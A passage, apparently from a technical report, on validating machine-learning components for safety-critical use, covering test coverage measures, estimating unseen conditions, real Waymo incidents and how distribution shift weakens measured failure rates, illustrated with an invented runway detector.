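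Ten parameters with five values each give 1,125 pairs of values to cover (45 pairs of parameters × 25 combinations of values) and 15,000 triples. Each test case covers 45 pairs of values, so a few dozen well-chosen cases, called a covering array, can cover all 1,125. *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2018) cites studies in which tests of two- to four-way combinations found more than 90% of software failures. Stefani and colleagues report that one of EASA's objectives anticipates pairwise coverage of the ODD parameters.

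Pairwise coverage would miss the worst condition for the invented detector. These four tests contain every possible pair of values for visibility, light and runway surface:

| Test (invented example) | Visibility | Light | Runway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fog | Night | Dry |
| 2 | Fog | Day | Wet |
| 3 | Clear | Night | Wet |
| 4 | Clear | Day | Dry |

The test set has 100% pairwise coverage, but no test combines fog, night and a wet runway. Three-way coverage would require a test of that combination, but could still miss a dangerous combination of four values. Ten parameters with five levels each have 131,250 four-value combinations.

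The 90% figure also comes from ordinary software, where, unlike in a learned component, one test of a faulty combination usually exposes the fault. The share of failed tests in a covering array is also not a failure rate, because the array doesn't include conditions in proportion to how often they occur. Half of the four tests above are in fog, compared with 5% of real approaches. *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems* (2024) uses an object detector to demonstrate the errors that arise when testers calculate pass and fail statistics from a covering array.

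The 2022 combinatorial testing paper also defines set-difference coverage, the proportion of *t*-way combinations in one dataset that do not appear in another. The developer of the invented detector could compare an airline's flight records with the reference dataset and list the combinations that occur in real flights but not in the dataset, without first having to decide which combinations are possible.

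All these counts depend on knowing which condition each item belongs to. *Specifying Operational Design Domain in Autonomous Driving for Comprehensive Data Evaluation* (Barzamini et al.) reports that ODD descriptions are often too vague to check whether a driving dataset contains a given condition. The paper presents a tool that uses AI models to make each term specific and then look for it in the images. The tool classified variants of lane markings with up to 96.8% accuracy, which is good enough for common conditions but not for rare ones. If a tool wrongly tags 3% of 10,000 images with a condition that only ten of them contain, it adds about 300 false examples to the ten real ones, and the condition appears well covered when it has almost no data.

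### Coverage inside the network

Some scores are computed from the network itself rather than from a list of conditions. *DeepXplore* (2017) introduced neuron coverage, the share of a network's units whose output exceeds a threshold for at least one test input. It is based on code coverage, the share of a program's lines that its tests run.

Neuron coverage can be very easy to achieve. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) reports that two images reached 100% coverage on a small network that classifies handwritten digits. But in the DeepXplore experiments, all 10,000 images from a standard digit set reached only 57.7% to 83.6% on three networks. The score seems to depend at least as much on the network and the threshold as on the test data.

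Researchers have since proposed many alternatives, and *ADEPT* (Kao, Burnham and colleagues, 2026) brings the main families together in one tool. Some measures divide each unit's output range into sections and count those the tests reach. "Surprise" scores measure how far the network's internal response to a test input is from its responses to the training data. Mutation scores count how many deliberately damaged copies of the network the tests distinguish from the original.

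Input distribution coverage works on image features. A second network, a variational autoencoder, compresses each image to a short list of numbers, and the tool calculates *t*-way coverage over the ranges of those numbers. The method can therefore count combinations of features that nobody named. But the autoencoder learns what the numbers represent from the images it receives, so if no image shows a low sun, probably none of the numbers represents one.

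A certifier would want to know whether a test set with a high coverage score finds more faults. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) reports an experiment in which researchers drew 60 subsets of test images at each of several sizes. They grouped the misclassified images into clusters to count distinct faults, then correlated the number of faults in each subset with its coverage scores. For a network that classifies small colour photographs, only three of the 35 correlations for seven neuron and surprise scores were statistically significant, and the largest was 0.36. For a digit classifier, one score had a correlation of −0.30 with subsets of 100 images and +0.32 with subsets of 200, which looks like noise. A simple measure of how varied the images were had higher correlations, from 0.25 to 0.39 across four networks, but these are still weak.

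Coverage is also a poor guide for creating new tests. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) repeated an earlier study and confirmed that altering images to raise coverage uncovers fewer defects than using gradient-based methods, which change each image in the direction that most increases the network's error.

Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, found a more basic problem, which is that adding tests can lower a leading score that measures how widely neuron outputs spread. If two tests produce outputs of +10 and −10, the variance is 100, and two more tests with outputs of +5 and −5 reduce it to 62.5. The score's inventors had proposed counting only the tests that raise it, but the result then depends on the order of the tests, and varied by up to 10.42% in the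 experiments.

Kim and colleagues also argue that nobody should expect a test set's coverage to match its ability to find faults. A test set of only extreme cases may find many faults but leave most ordinary cases untested. This is a fair defence of coverage as an idea, but it gives a certifier no reason to treat a high coverage score as evidence of safety.

Some evidence favours the scores. Kim and colleagues note that input distribution coverage has correlated strongly with fault detection. *TEASMA* (2023) presents a method for calibrating a score separately for each network. Engineers take subsets of the training set, measure how the score relates to the share of faults each subset detects, and use the fitted relation to predict how many faults a new test set will detect. This could help a developer with thousands of unlabelled images decide which to label first. However, the relation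 is based on faults that show up in the training data, so it is of little use for conditions that the training data lack.

### Conditions too rare to turn up

A developer who has identified a dangerous condition still has to find examples of it. Fog at night on a wet runway makes up 0.1% of the hypothetical detector's approaches, so a random set of 1,000 approaches has a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of containing none. A random set of 10,000 will contain about ten. If the detector finds the runway in all ten, its miss rate in that condition could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence, because 0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05. Its true miss rate is 20%, so it would find the runway in all ten about 11% of the time.

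To support a miss rate below 1% in this condition, the developer needs 299 such approaches without a miss. Drawing them at random would take about 299,000 approaches. Sending camera aircraft to wet airports on foggy nights is far cheaper.

This improves coverage but, as with dataset B, makes the dataset less representative. If the developer adds 290 of these approaches to the random 10,000, the detector will miss about 62 runways per 10,000 approaches in the dataset, compared with 6 in real operation. Weighting each condition by its real share corrects the average, provided the developer has recorded how each approach entered the dataset. But the estimated share is rough. Ten occurrences in 10,000 approaches are consistent with a true share of 0.05% to 0.18%, so at a miss rate of 20% the condition could contribute between 1 and 3.7 misses per 10,000 approaches.

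Weights also can't fill gaps within the condition, for example if the 290 extra approaches all come from a few nights at three or four airports.

### Estimating what the sample has missed

The total probability of all conditions that never appeared in a sample is its missing mass. It may seem impossible to estimate from the sample itself, but Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good found a way. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, propose using their method to judge whether a machine learning system has enough data. The estimate is

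missing mass ≈ f₁ / n

where n is the number of items and f₁ is the number of conditions that appear exactly once.

Suppose the developer of the invented detector takes 200 random approaches and sorts them into finer conditions by airport region, weather, light and runway surface:

| How often the condition appears (invented example) | Number of conditions | Number of approaches |
|---|---|---|
| Once | 12 | 12 |
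| Twice | 5 | 10 |
| Three times or more | 20 | 178 |
| Total | 37 | 200 |

The estimate is 12/200 = 6%, so about one new approach in 17 will be in a condition that the sample lacks. This works because removing an approach from the sample leaves its condition missing from the other 199 only if that condition appeared once. That happens for 12 of the 200 approaches, and each removal is a fair trial of how often a new approach is in a condition not seen before. The typical error of the estimate is about √(f₁ + 2f₂)/n, or 2.3 percentage points for this sample, where f₁ and f₂ are the numbers of conditions that appear once and twice.

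The method needs independent items. If the developer counts video frames and each approach supplies 2,000, every observed condition appears at least 2,000 times. Then f₁ is zero, and so is the estimated missing mass, even if some conditions remain unseen.

The estimate of missing mass also depends on how finely the developer divides the conditions. With only the four conditions in the original table, a random sample of 1,000 approaches has a 37% chance of containing no approach in fog at night on a wet runway. In nearly all of those samples, the other three conditions appear many times, so the estimate is zero even though the true missing mass is 0.1%. If the conditions are described in enough detail to make every approach unique, the estimate is 100%. The developer has to choose a level of detail at which approaches in the same condition are about equally hard for the detector, which requires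 some knowledge of what makes them hard.

Pal and colleagues' results show how much the choice of categories matters. They cut motion-sensor recordings from two people into 1,533 five-second windows. Sorting the windows by activity gave 14 conditions, adding the tilt of the sensor gave 44, and also adding the intensity of movement gave 78. With a still finer division, they report that about 95% of the probability lies in conditions with fewer than five examples, and they find about the same share in the records of 275 hospital admissions. However, they calculate these shares from observed frequencies and not with the Good–Turing formula, so conditions that never appeared add nothing to the total. The 95% shows how thinly the data are spread over the chosen categories and does not estimate the chance of meeting a new condition.

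Missing mass is not a failure rate either, since a detector may cope well with conditions it has never met. If M is the missing mass, the overall miss rate is

R = (1 − M) · R_seen + M · R_unseen

In the example with 200 approaches, M is about 6%. If the detector misses 1 runway in 50 in the unseen conditions, those conditions alone contribute 12 misses per 10,000 approaches, which exceeds the limit of 10.

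### Judging whether a scenario database is complete

Developers of automated cars often test on a database of traffic scenarios, such as a car cutting in or an unprotected left turn. *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (2023) classifies each scenario by which features are present, so n independent features give 2ⁿ classes. With three features there are eight classes, and a database that contains only one of them covers 12.5%. Some combinations are impossible (a car cannot overtake without a second lane), so the method arranges the features in a tree that excludes them.

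A coverage score can reach 100% even if the scenario database is incomplete. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment* (2024) scores more than 200,000 scenarios in ten categories, taken from HighD, a public dataset of motorway traffic. The scores measure whether the scenarios cover the operational design domain (ODD) and whether they include everything relevant in the recordings. Coverage reached 100% under certain conditions, but the paper leaves the completeness of the recordings themselves to future work.

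Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, study completeness using the coupon collector's problem, which asks how many packets a collector must buy to get every picture in a set. The pictures correspond to scenario categories, each with a probability estimated from the data. To account for unknown categories, the team adds an imaginary one with probability p_new. A simulation draws scenarios until every category has appeared, and repeats this many times to find how many draws are enough with, say, 95% confidence.

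The result depends on p_new, which the developer chooses. If a single unseen category makes up 1 in 1,000 scenarios, the developer has a 95% chance of seeing it within 2,995 scenarios. One hundred unseen categories that each make up 1 in 100,000 scenarios are just as common in total, but the developer would see only about three of them in 2,995 scenarios. Seeing all 100 with 95% confidence would take about 760,000 scenarios. The Good–Turing estimate handles this case better because the three observed categories would each appear once, giving an estimate that about 1 in 1,000 scenarios is still of a new kind.

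Roßberg and colleagues object that tag-based methods cannot detect a scenario that the tags do not describe. Their method uses a neural network to sort scenarios into categories without tags. But the number of categories is fixed in advance, and the network assigns each scenario to the nearest one, however far away it is. A new kind of scenario would therefore be placed in an existing category and go unnoticed unless the developer also checked the distance.

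### When most surprises are different

Philip Koopman, an automated-vehicle safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018) that rare surprises may prevent the usual way of improving a system from working. Developers usually drive the vehicle until something fails, fix the problem and resume driving. This works if a few kinds of surprise account for most failures, but if a very large number of rare kinds together make up much of the risk (a heavy tail), each fix removes almost none of that risk.

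The next table compares two hypothetical cars that each meet a surprise once every 1,000 hours on average. Engineers drive each car for 100,000 hours and fix how it handles every kind of surprise it meets.

| Invented example | Ten kinds of surprise | 10,000 kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of each kind | Once in 10,000 hours | Once in 10 million hours |
| Surprises in 100,000 hours | About 100 | About 100 |
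| Different kinds met | All 10 | About 100 |
| Kinds met exactly once | None | About 99 |
| Rate of unfixed surprises afterwards | Practically zero | 1 in 1,010 hours |

The two test records contain similar numbers of surprises but very different numbers of kinds that appeared only once. Good–Turing is therefore a practical way to test whether Koopman's worry applies to a particular system. If nearly every failure in the log is of a new kind, more driving and fixing will not help much.

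A truly random sample of operation can bound the combined effect of unexpected conditions without anyone listing them, because every miss counts regardless of its cause. If the hypothetical detector completed 2,995 random approaches without a miss, the zero-failure bound would cover low sun, spilled foam, a flock of birds and any other conditions nobody had listed. Where the required failure rate is modest and random sampling is possible, this method handles unlisted conditions better than any coverage score.

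The bound no longer helps when the requirement is too strict for any sample to support, as with road deaths, the case Koopman has in mind. It also doesn't show the developer what to fix. And it counts every miss equally, though a miss in thick fog may be fatal while one in clear weather, when the pilots can see the runway themselves, may do no harm. Pal and colleagues suggest weighting each condition by its consequences, but someone then has to supply a weight for conditions nobody has named.

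Rare events that affect many trials at once are even harder to cover. If an event happens about once in ten years and disrupts every airport in a region for a day, a year of data has about a 90% chance of missing it, whether the year contains 3,000 approaches or three million. The developer therefore has to measure coverage of such events by the number of years observed.

### Dark traffic signals and stopped school buses

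A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 was an event of this kind. A substation fire cut off about 130,000 customers, and traffic signals went dark over much of the city. Some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at the dark junctions and blocked traffic, and the company suspended its service that evening.

In a statement a few days later, Waymo said that it had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and that they had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car sometimes sends a request for a remote worker to confirm its interpretation of the situation. The power cut produced so many requests at once that they backed up, and some cars waited too long for an answer. The company said it would give its cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively.

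Waymo had identified dark junctions as a condition, designed for them and probably met them many times before. A test set with one dark junction per item could have shown excellent results, because the trouble came from many cars asking for help at once, which no single item contains. The 7,000 crossings all took place during the same power cut, so they amount to close to one trial of how the service copes with power cuts.

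Waymo's cars showed a different weakness around school buses. In the United States, drivers generally have to stop when a school bus stops with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In October 2025 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened an investigation after a video showed a Waymo car driving around such a bus in Atlanta. The Austin school district then reported that Waymo cars had illegally passed its buses 19 times since the start of the school year, including at least five times after Waymo had updated the software to fix the problem. In December Waymo recalled the software in about 3,000 vehicles.

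Any sensible list of conditions for an American city would include a stopped school bus, which is not especially rare. The cases show that a filled cell is weak evidence, because the bus may be partly hidden, at an angle or across a junction. The 19 cases do not give a failure rate, because they leave out the stopped buses that the cars handled correctly. The five later cases also show that after a fix, a developer needs new tests that cover more versions of the condition than the one that prompted the fix.

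### Simulated, synthetic and imagined cases

Simulation can produce rare events much faster than waiting for them. In importance sampling, the simulator draws rare conditions more often than they really occur and corrects for this with a weight:

R̂ = (1/n) · Σ L(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

Here L is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, p is the real probability of condition xᵢ, and q is the probability with which the simulator draws it. If fog at night on a wet runway has a real probability of 0.1%, but a simulator for the invented detector draws it in 25% of runs, each miss in that condition counts as 0.004 of a miss. This is the same correction as in a stratified dataset, but it also works for continuous quantities such as fog density.

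Subset simulation suits failures so rare that nobody knows where to look. Suppose a collision happens in one simulated encounter in a million. Engineers who simulate encounters at random would need about 100 million runs to see 100 collisions. Instead, they can run 1,000 encounters, keep the tenth in which the aircraft came closest, start new runs from slight variations of those, and repeat. The probability of a collision is the product of the probabilities at each stage:

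P(collision) = P(stage 1) × P(stage 2, given stage 1) × …

Six stages, each with a probability of one in ten, reach one in a million after about 6,000 runs. The runs are not independent, so the estimate is less precise than that number suggests. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* describes earlier work that combined this method with a model of how operating parameters depend on each other, to steer the search towards realistic combinations.

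Other tools search only for failures. The 2018 work on simulated testing of automated vehicles uses a covering array to choose discrete settings, then adjusts continuous ones to try to make the simulated car violate its requirements. Like triggered collection, such a search can show that a failure is possible, but not how often it will occur.

All these methods find failures in the simulator, so their results apply to real operation only if the simulated world behaves like the real one and the probabilities p are right. For example, if the programmers left out low sun, no number of runs will include it.

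Synthetic images raise the same question about realism. A graphics program can draw a wet runway on a foggy night, and a generative model can turn a photograph of a clear evening into a similar scene. These images are useful in training, but to use them in validation, the developer has to show that the detector fails on them about as often as on real ones. That requires real examples of the condition. If the detector misses two of ten real approaches, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 56%, a range so wide that almost any synthetic result would be consistent with it. Synthetic data are therefore easiest to check for common conditions, where they are least needed. The most reasonable plan is to collect a few hundred real examples of each condition already known to be dangerous and use synthetic images to explore variations around them.

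Experts can think of conditions that have never happened. Road-vehicle engineers do this in a discipline called safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which deals with hazards that arise when nothing has broken. *Tests and Audit Requirements* (Régnier, Girard-Satabin and colleagues) includes SOTIF in its recommendations for testing automated vehicles in France. Analysts start from a hazard, identify weaknesses in the system that could lead to it, and look for triggering conditions that would expose those weaknesses. For the invented detector, they might start from an aircraft lining up with the wrong strip of tarmac. They would then list other things that look like a runway to a camera, such as taxiways, motorways and runways under construction.

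A checklist helps identify less obvious conditions. EASA's MLEAP report describes unusual inputs at the level of the pixel, domain, object, scene and whole scenario. For the runway detector, a speck on the lens is a pixel-level input and an aircraft stopped on the runway is a scene-level one, and a list of weather conditions would omit both.

Hazard analysis can't estimate how common a condition is, and nobody can prove that a list of hazards is complete. But two teams working separately can roughly estimate how many conditions they have missed. If one team lists 40 triggering conditions, the other lists 30, and 20 appear on both lists, the second team found half of what the first team found. If it also found half of all the conditions that exist, there are about 60. The teams listed 50 between them, so they missed about 10. The true number is probably higher, because experts with similar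 training tend to overlook the same conditions.

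## How distribution shift weakens the validation claim

A measured failure rate applies to the distribution that supplied the test data. Pai accepts that his runway-sign detector's chance of missing a sign stays constant only while the distribution of its inputs is stable, and that anyone who states this chance should consider how long the stability will last. A certified network's failure rate can rise even though its weights are fixed, because airports, cameras, procedures and pilots change.

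### Three kinds of shift

Write x for an input and y for its correct output. Their joint distribution factors in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x) = P(y) · P(x | y)

Here P(y | x) describes the correct outputs for a given input, and P(x | y) describes the inputs that go with a given correct output.

In covariate shift, P(x) changes and P(y | x) stays the same. The usual cause is a move to a new site. If the hypothetical runway detector moves to a foggier airport, foggy images become more common, but the correct answer for each image stays the same.

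In label-frequency shift, P(y) changes and P(x | y) stays the same. A change of procedure can cause it, for example when a hospital that monitored only heart patients starts to monitor everyone. Early heartbeats become rarer, but they still look the same on the electrocardiogram. In Wang's calculation for early beats, this kind of shift reduced the share of detections that were correct from 97% to 10%.

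In concept shift, P(y | x) changes. Suppose a detector reports the runway's direction relative to the aircraft's nose, and mechanics refit the camera two degrees lower. An image identical to one in the test set now needs a different answer.

The component can also cause a shift. Pilots who trust the detector may continue approaches in fog that they would once have abandoned, which causes covariate shift. A medical alarm can cause concept shift by changing what doctors do and record, and therefore what later counts as a correct alarm.

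These kinds overlap when the input doesn't fully determine the correct output. Sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the organs and often kills, is an example. Suppose a set of vital signs is five times as common in patients with sepsis as in other patients. By Bayes' rule, a patient with those signs has a 28% chance of sepsis in a hospital where 7.1% of patients have it, and a 10% chance where 2.2% do. The disease looks the same in both hospitals, but a risk score tuned in the first will overstate the risk in the second.

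### The invented detector at a new airport

Suppose an airline uses the hypothetical detector at a new airport, where 4% of approaches are in ordinary fog and 1% are in fog at night on a wet runway. The shares of clear days and fog-free nights are unchanged.

| Condition (invented example) | Miss rate | Share at validation | Share at new airport | Misses per 10,000 at validation | Misses per 10,000 at new airport |
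|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 1 in 10,000 | 80% | 80% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Night | 5 in 10,000 | 15% | 15% | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Fog | 5 in 1,000 | 4.9% | 4% | 2.45 | 2.00 |
| Fog at night, wet runway | 1 in 5 | 0.1% | 1% | 2.00 | 20.00 |
| All approaches | | 100% | 100% | 6.0 | 23.6 |

The miss rate almost quadruples, to more than twice the limit of 10 in 10,000, although the detector is no worse in any condition. The rate rises because 90 of every 10,000 approaches have moved from a condition in which the detector misses 1 runway in 200 to one in which it misses 1 in 5.

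If the requirement applies to each airport separately, the detector does not meet it. If the requirement applies to the airline's whole operation, the detector still meets it when the new airport receives 5% of all approaches, because the average failure rate is then 6.9 in 10,000. The average exceeds 10 in 10,000 once the new airport receives more than about 23% of approaches. A safety case therefore has to specify whether its failure rate applies to the fleet as a whole or to every site the fleet serves.

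### How far the error rate can move

Even a developer who doesn't know the miss rate in each condition can limit the damage from a shift. Let pᵢ be the old share of condition i, qᵢ its new share, and Lᵢ the miss rate there, which stays the same. Then

R_new − R_old = Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ) · Lᵢ

Each Lᵢ lies between 0 and 1. The sum is therefore largest when the component always fails in the conditions that became more common and never fails in those that became rarer. In that case it equals the total of all the increases in share, which is the total variation distance (TV) between the two distributions. The same reasoning limits a fall in the error rate, so

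|R_new − R_old| ≤ TV

Fog at night on a wet runway is the only condition that is more common at the new airport, so the total variation distance (TV) is 0.01 − 0.001 = 0.009. The bound therefore allows the overall miss rate to rise by up to 90 in 10,000, while the actual rise is 17.6 in 10,000. If the developer could show that the miss rate is at most 20% in every condition, including those nobody has sampled, the bound would shrink to 0.2 × 0.009, or 18 in 10,000, which is close to the actual rise.

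Replacing the four conditions with every possible pair of input and correct output extends the derivation to all three kinds of shift. The distance must then be measured between the full distributions. Comparing only the named conditions can understate it, because fog at one airport may look different from fog at another.

The bound gives a guarantee only for very small shifts. The hypothetical detector's rate is 6 in 10,000 and its limit is 10 in 10,000, so the guarantee holds only if the distance is at most 0.0004.

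Developers who follow Stefani and colleagues at DLR will have a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence D and not a total variation distance. A standard result, Pinsker's inequality, connects the two:

TV ≤ √(D/2)

The DLR study does not make this conversion. At D = 0.05, the top of its "excellent" band, the inequality allows a distance of up to √0.025 = 0.158. The error rate in use could therefore be up to 15.8 percentage points higher than the measured one, when the requirement is 0.1%. A simple shift in conditions can come close to this limit. If 57.8% of operation is by day and 42.2% by night, and the dataset has these shares reversed, the divergence is 0.049 and the distance is 0.156. Pinsker's inequality guarantees a distance of 0.001 or less only if the divergence is at most 0.000002, which is 25,000 times smaller than the top of the band.

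These are worst cases, and few components fail on exactly the inputs that become more common, but the invented detector nearly does. A dataset with the old shares, compared with the new airport's shares, has a KL divergence of 0.015, which rates as excellent, and a Cramér's V of 0.101, just inside the "good" band. By the DLR criterion, the old data would still count as representative of an airport where the detector misses almost four times as many runways.

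### A bound with a term nobody can observe

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, studied models that learn from one distribution, the source, and work in another, the target. Their first theorem states that

target error ≤ source error + d₁ + (disagreement between the two domains about the correct output)

The distance d₁ is twice the total variation distance, so for the new airport it is 0.018. The last term measures concept shift as the average difference between the two domains' correct outputs for the same input. In *Lecture 2*, Tian (2024) gives a bound of the same form and labels its two terms "covariate shift" and "posterior drift".

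Nobody can reliably estimate the distance d₁ from finite samples without knowing something about the distributions. For example, two sets of photographs from the same airport will probably share no images, so a naive comparison would give the maximum distance. d₁ also counts differences that would never affect a model's output.

The second theorem in the same paper therefore uses a narrower distance. Take a family of models, such as all the networks with a given design. Any two of them disagree on some set of inputs, and that set may be more probable in one domain than in the other. The largest such difference in probability is half of a quantity written d_HΔH. Leaving out the sampling error,

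ε_T ≤ ε_S + ½ · d_HΔH + λ

where ε_S and ε_T are the source and target errors. The developer can estimate d_HΔH without any correct outputs, by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. The sampling error is large, however. For a family with a VC dimension of one million, the developer would need some 670 million unlabelled images from each domain just to bring that term below 1.

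The last term, λ, is the smallest combined source and target error that any single model in the family achieves. Calculating it requires correct outputs from the target domain, and a developer with enough of those could score the detector on them directly. λ alone can also make the bound too large to be useful. If the best model in the family missed 4 runways in 10,000 at the old airports and 7 in 10,000 at the new one, λ would be 11 in 10,000, which is above the hypothetical detector's limit.

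Ben-David and colleagues focus on the case where λ is small, since otherwise there is no point in moving a model between domains. That is sensible for a spam filter, one of their examples. In a safety case, it amounts to assuming that no serious concept shift has occurred, and the developer has to justify that assumption from knowledge of the new site.

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that every learning method needs such an assumption if it has no correct outputs from the target. In one of their examples, the inputs are evenly spaced points on a line. The source inputs are the odd-numbered points, where the correct answer is always "no", and the target inputs are the even-numbered points, where it is always "yes". A single rule (odd means no, even means yes) is right in both domains, so this is pure covariate shift. Any stretch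 of the line contains nearly the same share of source inputs as of target inputs, so the two domains look almost identical to a family of models that each cut the line at one point. Yet a model that always answers "no" is right on every source input and wrong on every target input.

The total variation distance in this example is 1, because no point belongs to both domains. The simple bound therefore holds but is too loose to be useful. The narrower distance is close to zero, and λ accounts for nearly all of the risk.

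### Reweighting the old test data

Developers who know the new airport's mix of conditions can often reuse their old test results. They weight each result by its condition's share of approaches at the new airport divided by its share in the old tests. Importance sampling uses the same kind of weighting on simulated runs. An approach in fog at night on a wet runway gets a weight of 10, because its share has risen from 0.1% to 1%. An approach in ordinary fog gets 0.82, and all other approaches get 1.

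Dataset B has 500 approaches in each condition, so the developer can estimate the overall miss rate at the new airport by multiplying each condition's measured miss rate by that condition's share at the new airport and adding the results. The estimate will typically be within about 4.5 in 10,000 of the true rate of 23.6 in 10,000, which is precise enough to show a breach of the limit before the first flight. The only new data needed are the airport's weather records.

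Dataset A, with 2,000 approaches drawn at random, contains only two in the dangerous condition. If the detector's results in the other conditions match its true rates, the reweighted estimate has three possible values:

| Result on the two approaches (invented example) | Probability | Estimated misses per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Finds both runways | 64% | 3.6 |
| Misses one | 32% | 53.6 |
| Misses both | 4% | 103.6 |

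None of these is near 23.6, and the most likely one suggests that the new airport is safe. Effective sample size, a common check on reweighted data, would not reveal the problem either. It is calculated as (Σw)²/Σw², where w is the weight of each item, and for dataset A it is about 1,850 out of 2,000. This looks reassuring because it depends only on the weights, not on where the detector fails.

If the old data contain no approaches in the dangerous condition, as happens in about one random dataset in seven, there are none to weight, and the estimate will again be about 3.6. The developer has to find the gap by comparing the list of conditions with the new airport's weather, and then collect the missing approaches.

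Reweighting also assumes that the detector's miss rate within each condition is the same at both airports. Sea fog may hide a runway differently from fog over farmland, and the new airport may have weaker runway lights. Dividing the conditions more finely makes the assumption safer but leaves fewer examples of each. If no list of conditions is adequate, the developer can train a classifier on equal numbers of old and new images and give each old image the weight a/(1 − a), where a is the classifier's estimated probability that the image is new. This method fails if the classifier can separate the two sets perfectly, because all the old images then get a weight of almost zero.

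Ben-David, Luu and colleagues are sceptical of reweighting. They point out that it needs very large samples, and they construct pairs of tasks that look identical in the available data, although reweighting helps greatly in one and does great harm in the other. These examples involve reweighting data to train a new model, so they do not rule out rescoring a detector whose weights are fixed. The need for large samples applies in both cases, as dataset A shows.

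### What unlabelled field data cannot reveal

Once a component is in service, it receives many inputs, few of which are labelled with the correct output. Every flight with the hypothetical runway detector produces images, but somebody has to mark the runway in them before they can be used to check the detector. Unlabelled images are enough to estimate how P(x) has changed, but not to detect a change in P(y | x) alone.

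Suppose an airport with two parallel runways turns one of them into a taxiway but leaves the paint as it was. Approaching aircraft capture the same images as before, and because the detector's weights are fixed, its outputs and stated confidence don't change either. But some of those outputs are now wrong. An alarm that uses only images and outputs will behave as it did before the change, however sophisticated its statistic. If the developer tuned it to give a false alarm in 5% of weeks, it will still sound in 5% of weeks.

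Correct outputs from both periods also can't show on their own whether the underlying rule has changed. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues note that when there are far more possible inputs than samples, the same input will rarely occur in both periods. Almost any set of correct outputs is then consistent with a single unchanged rule. The developer has to decide which images are similar enough that they should get the same output, which again requires knowing the task.

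Unlabelled data are more useful to a developer who can justify an assumption about what has stayed the same. In a pure label-frequency shift, an algorithm's sensitivity Se and specificity Sp do not change, so the share a of items that it flags reveals the real frequency π:

π = (a − (1 − Sp)) / (Se + Sp − 1)

At the 95% sensitivity and 99.8% specificity used earlier for the heartbeat algorithm, if it flags 1% of beats, about 0.84% of all beats are early. But the unlabelled data would fit equally well if worn electrodes had lowered the specificity to 99% and there were no early beats at all, because the algorithm would still flag 1% of beats.

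Checking a modest sample of approaches can rule out very high miss rates. If people check 299 randomly chosen approaches at the new airport and find no misses, the miss rate there is below 1% with 95% confidence. A check of this size would detect the effect of a refitted camera or a converted runway, but not a rise in the miss rate from 6 to 23.6 in 10,000.

### The ImageNet retest

An experiment in image recognition shows how hard it is to avoid an unintended distribution shift. ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs that researchers have long used to compare image classifiers. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built a second test set by following the original procedure as closely as they could. They took photographs from the same website, Flickr, uploaded at around the same time as the originals, and hired workers through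 the same online service to check the labels with the same instructions.

Every classifier was less accurate on the 10,000 new images, usually by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best classifier's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, so its error rate rose from 17.1% to 27.8%. The team repeated the test on CIFAR-10, a collection of much smaller images, and found drops of 3 to 15 points. The best classifier there fell only from 98.4% to 95.5%.

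To find the cause, Recht and colleagues split the difference between old and new error into three parts:

L_S − L_S′ = (L_S − L_D) + (L_D − L_D′) + (L_D′ − L_S′)

L_S and L_S′ are the errors measured on the old and new test sets, and L_D and L_D′ are the true errors on the distributions behind them. The difference between L_S and L_D is the effect of years of tuning on the old test set, the difference between L_D and L_D′ is the effect of distribution shift, and the difference between L_D′ and L_S′ is sampling error. With 10,000 images, sampling error accounts for about one percentage point at most. Tuning should have inflated the newest classifiers' scores most, since they followed the most rounds of tuning, but the ranking hardly changed, and each point of accuracy gained on the old ImageNet test set went with a gain of about 1.1 points on the new one. That left distribution shift as the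 main explanation. When the team used only the easiest candidate photographs, the classifiers recovered almost exactly their original scores.

*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traced most of the shift to the way Recht and colleagues matched the difficulty of the new images to that of the old ones. They had measured each photograph's selection frequency, the share of workers who agreed that it showed the labelled object, and chosen new photographs whose frequencies matched those of the old ones. But each measurement was noisy because it came from only about ten workers, and the pool of candidates contained more confusing photographs than ImageNet did. A candidate with a measured frequency of 75% was therefore likely to be a harder photograph whose measurement was too high by chance.

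The same thing happens with coins. If someone flips a large pile of fair coins ten times each and keeps those that land heads every time, the kept coins are still fair, even though their record is identical to that of two-headed coins.

In a simplified model with n workers per photograph, the new set becomes a mixture of the intended distribution and the distribution of the candidate pool, and the pool's part is

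(α + β) / (n + α + β)

where α and β describe the spread of selection frequencies in the pool. With ten workers and α = β = 2, the values that Engstrom and colleagues use as an illustration, 29% of the new set would follow the harder distribution.

The team then measured the frequencies again with 40 workers per image. The old images averaged 85.2% and the new ones 80.7%, whereas the new ones had scored slightly higher in the first measurement. After correcting for the bias, the team estimated that only 3.6 (± 1.5) of the 11.7 points of lost accuracy remained unexplained. Most of the drop came from the way the new test was built, so the classifiers had held up much better than the retest first suggested.

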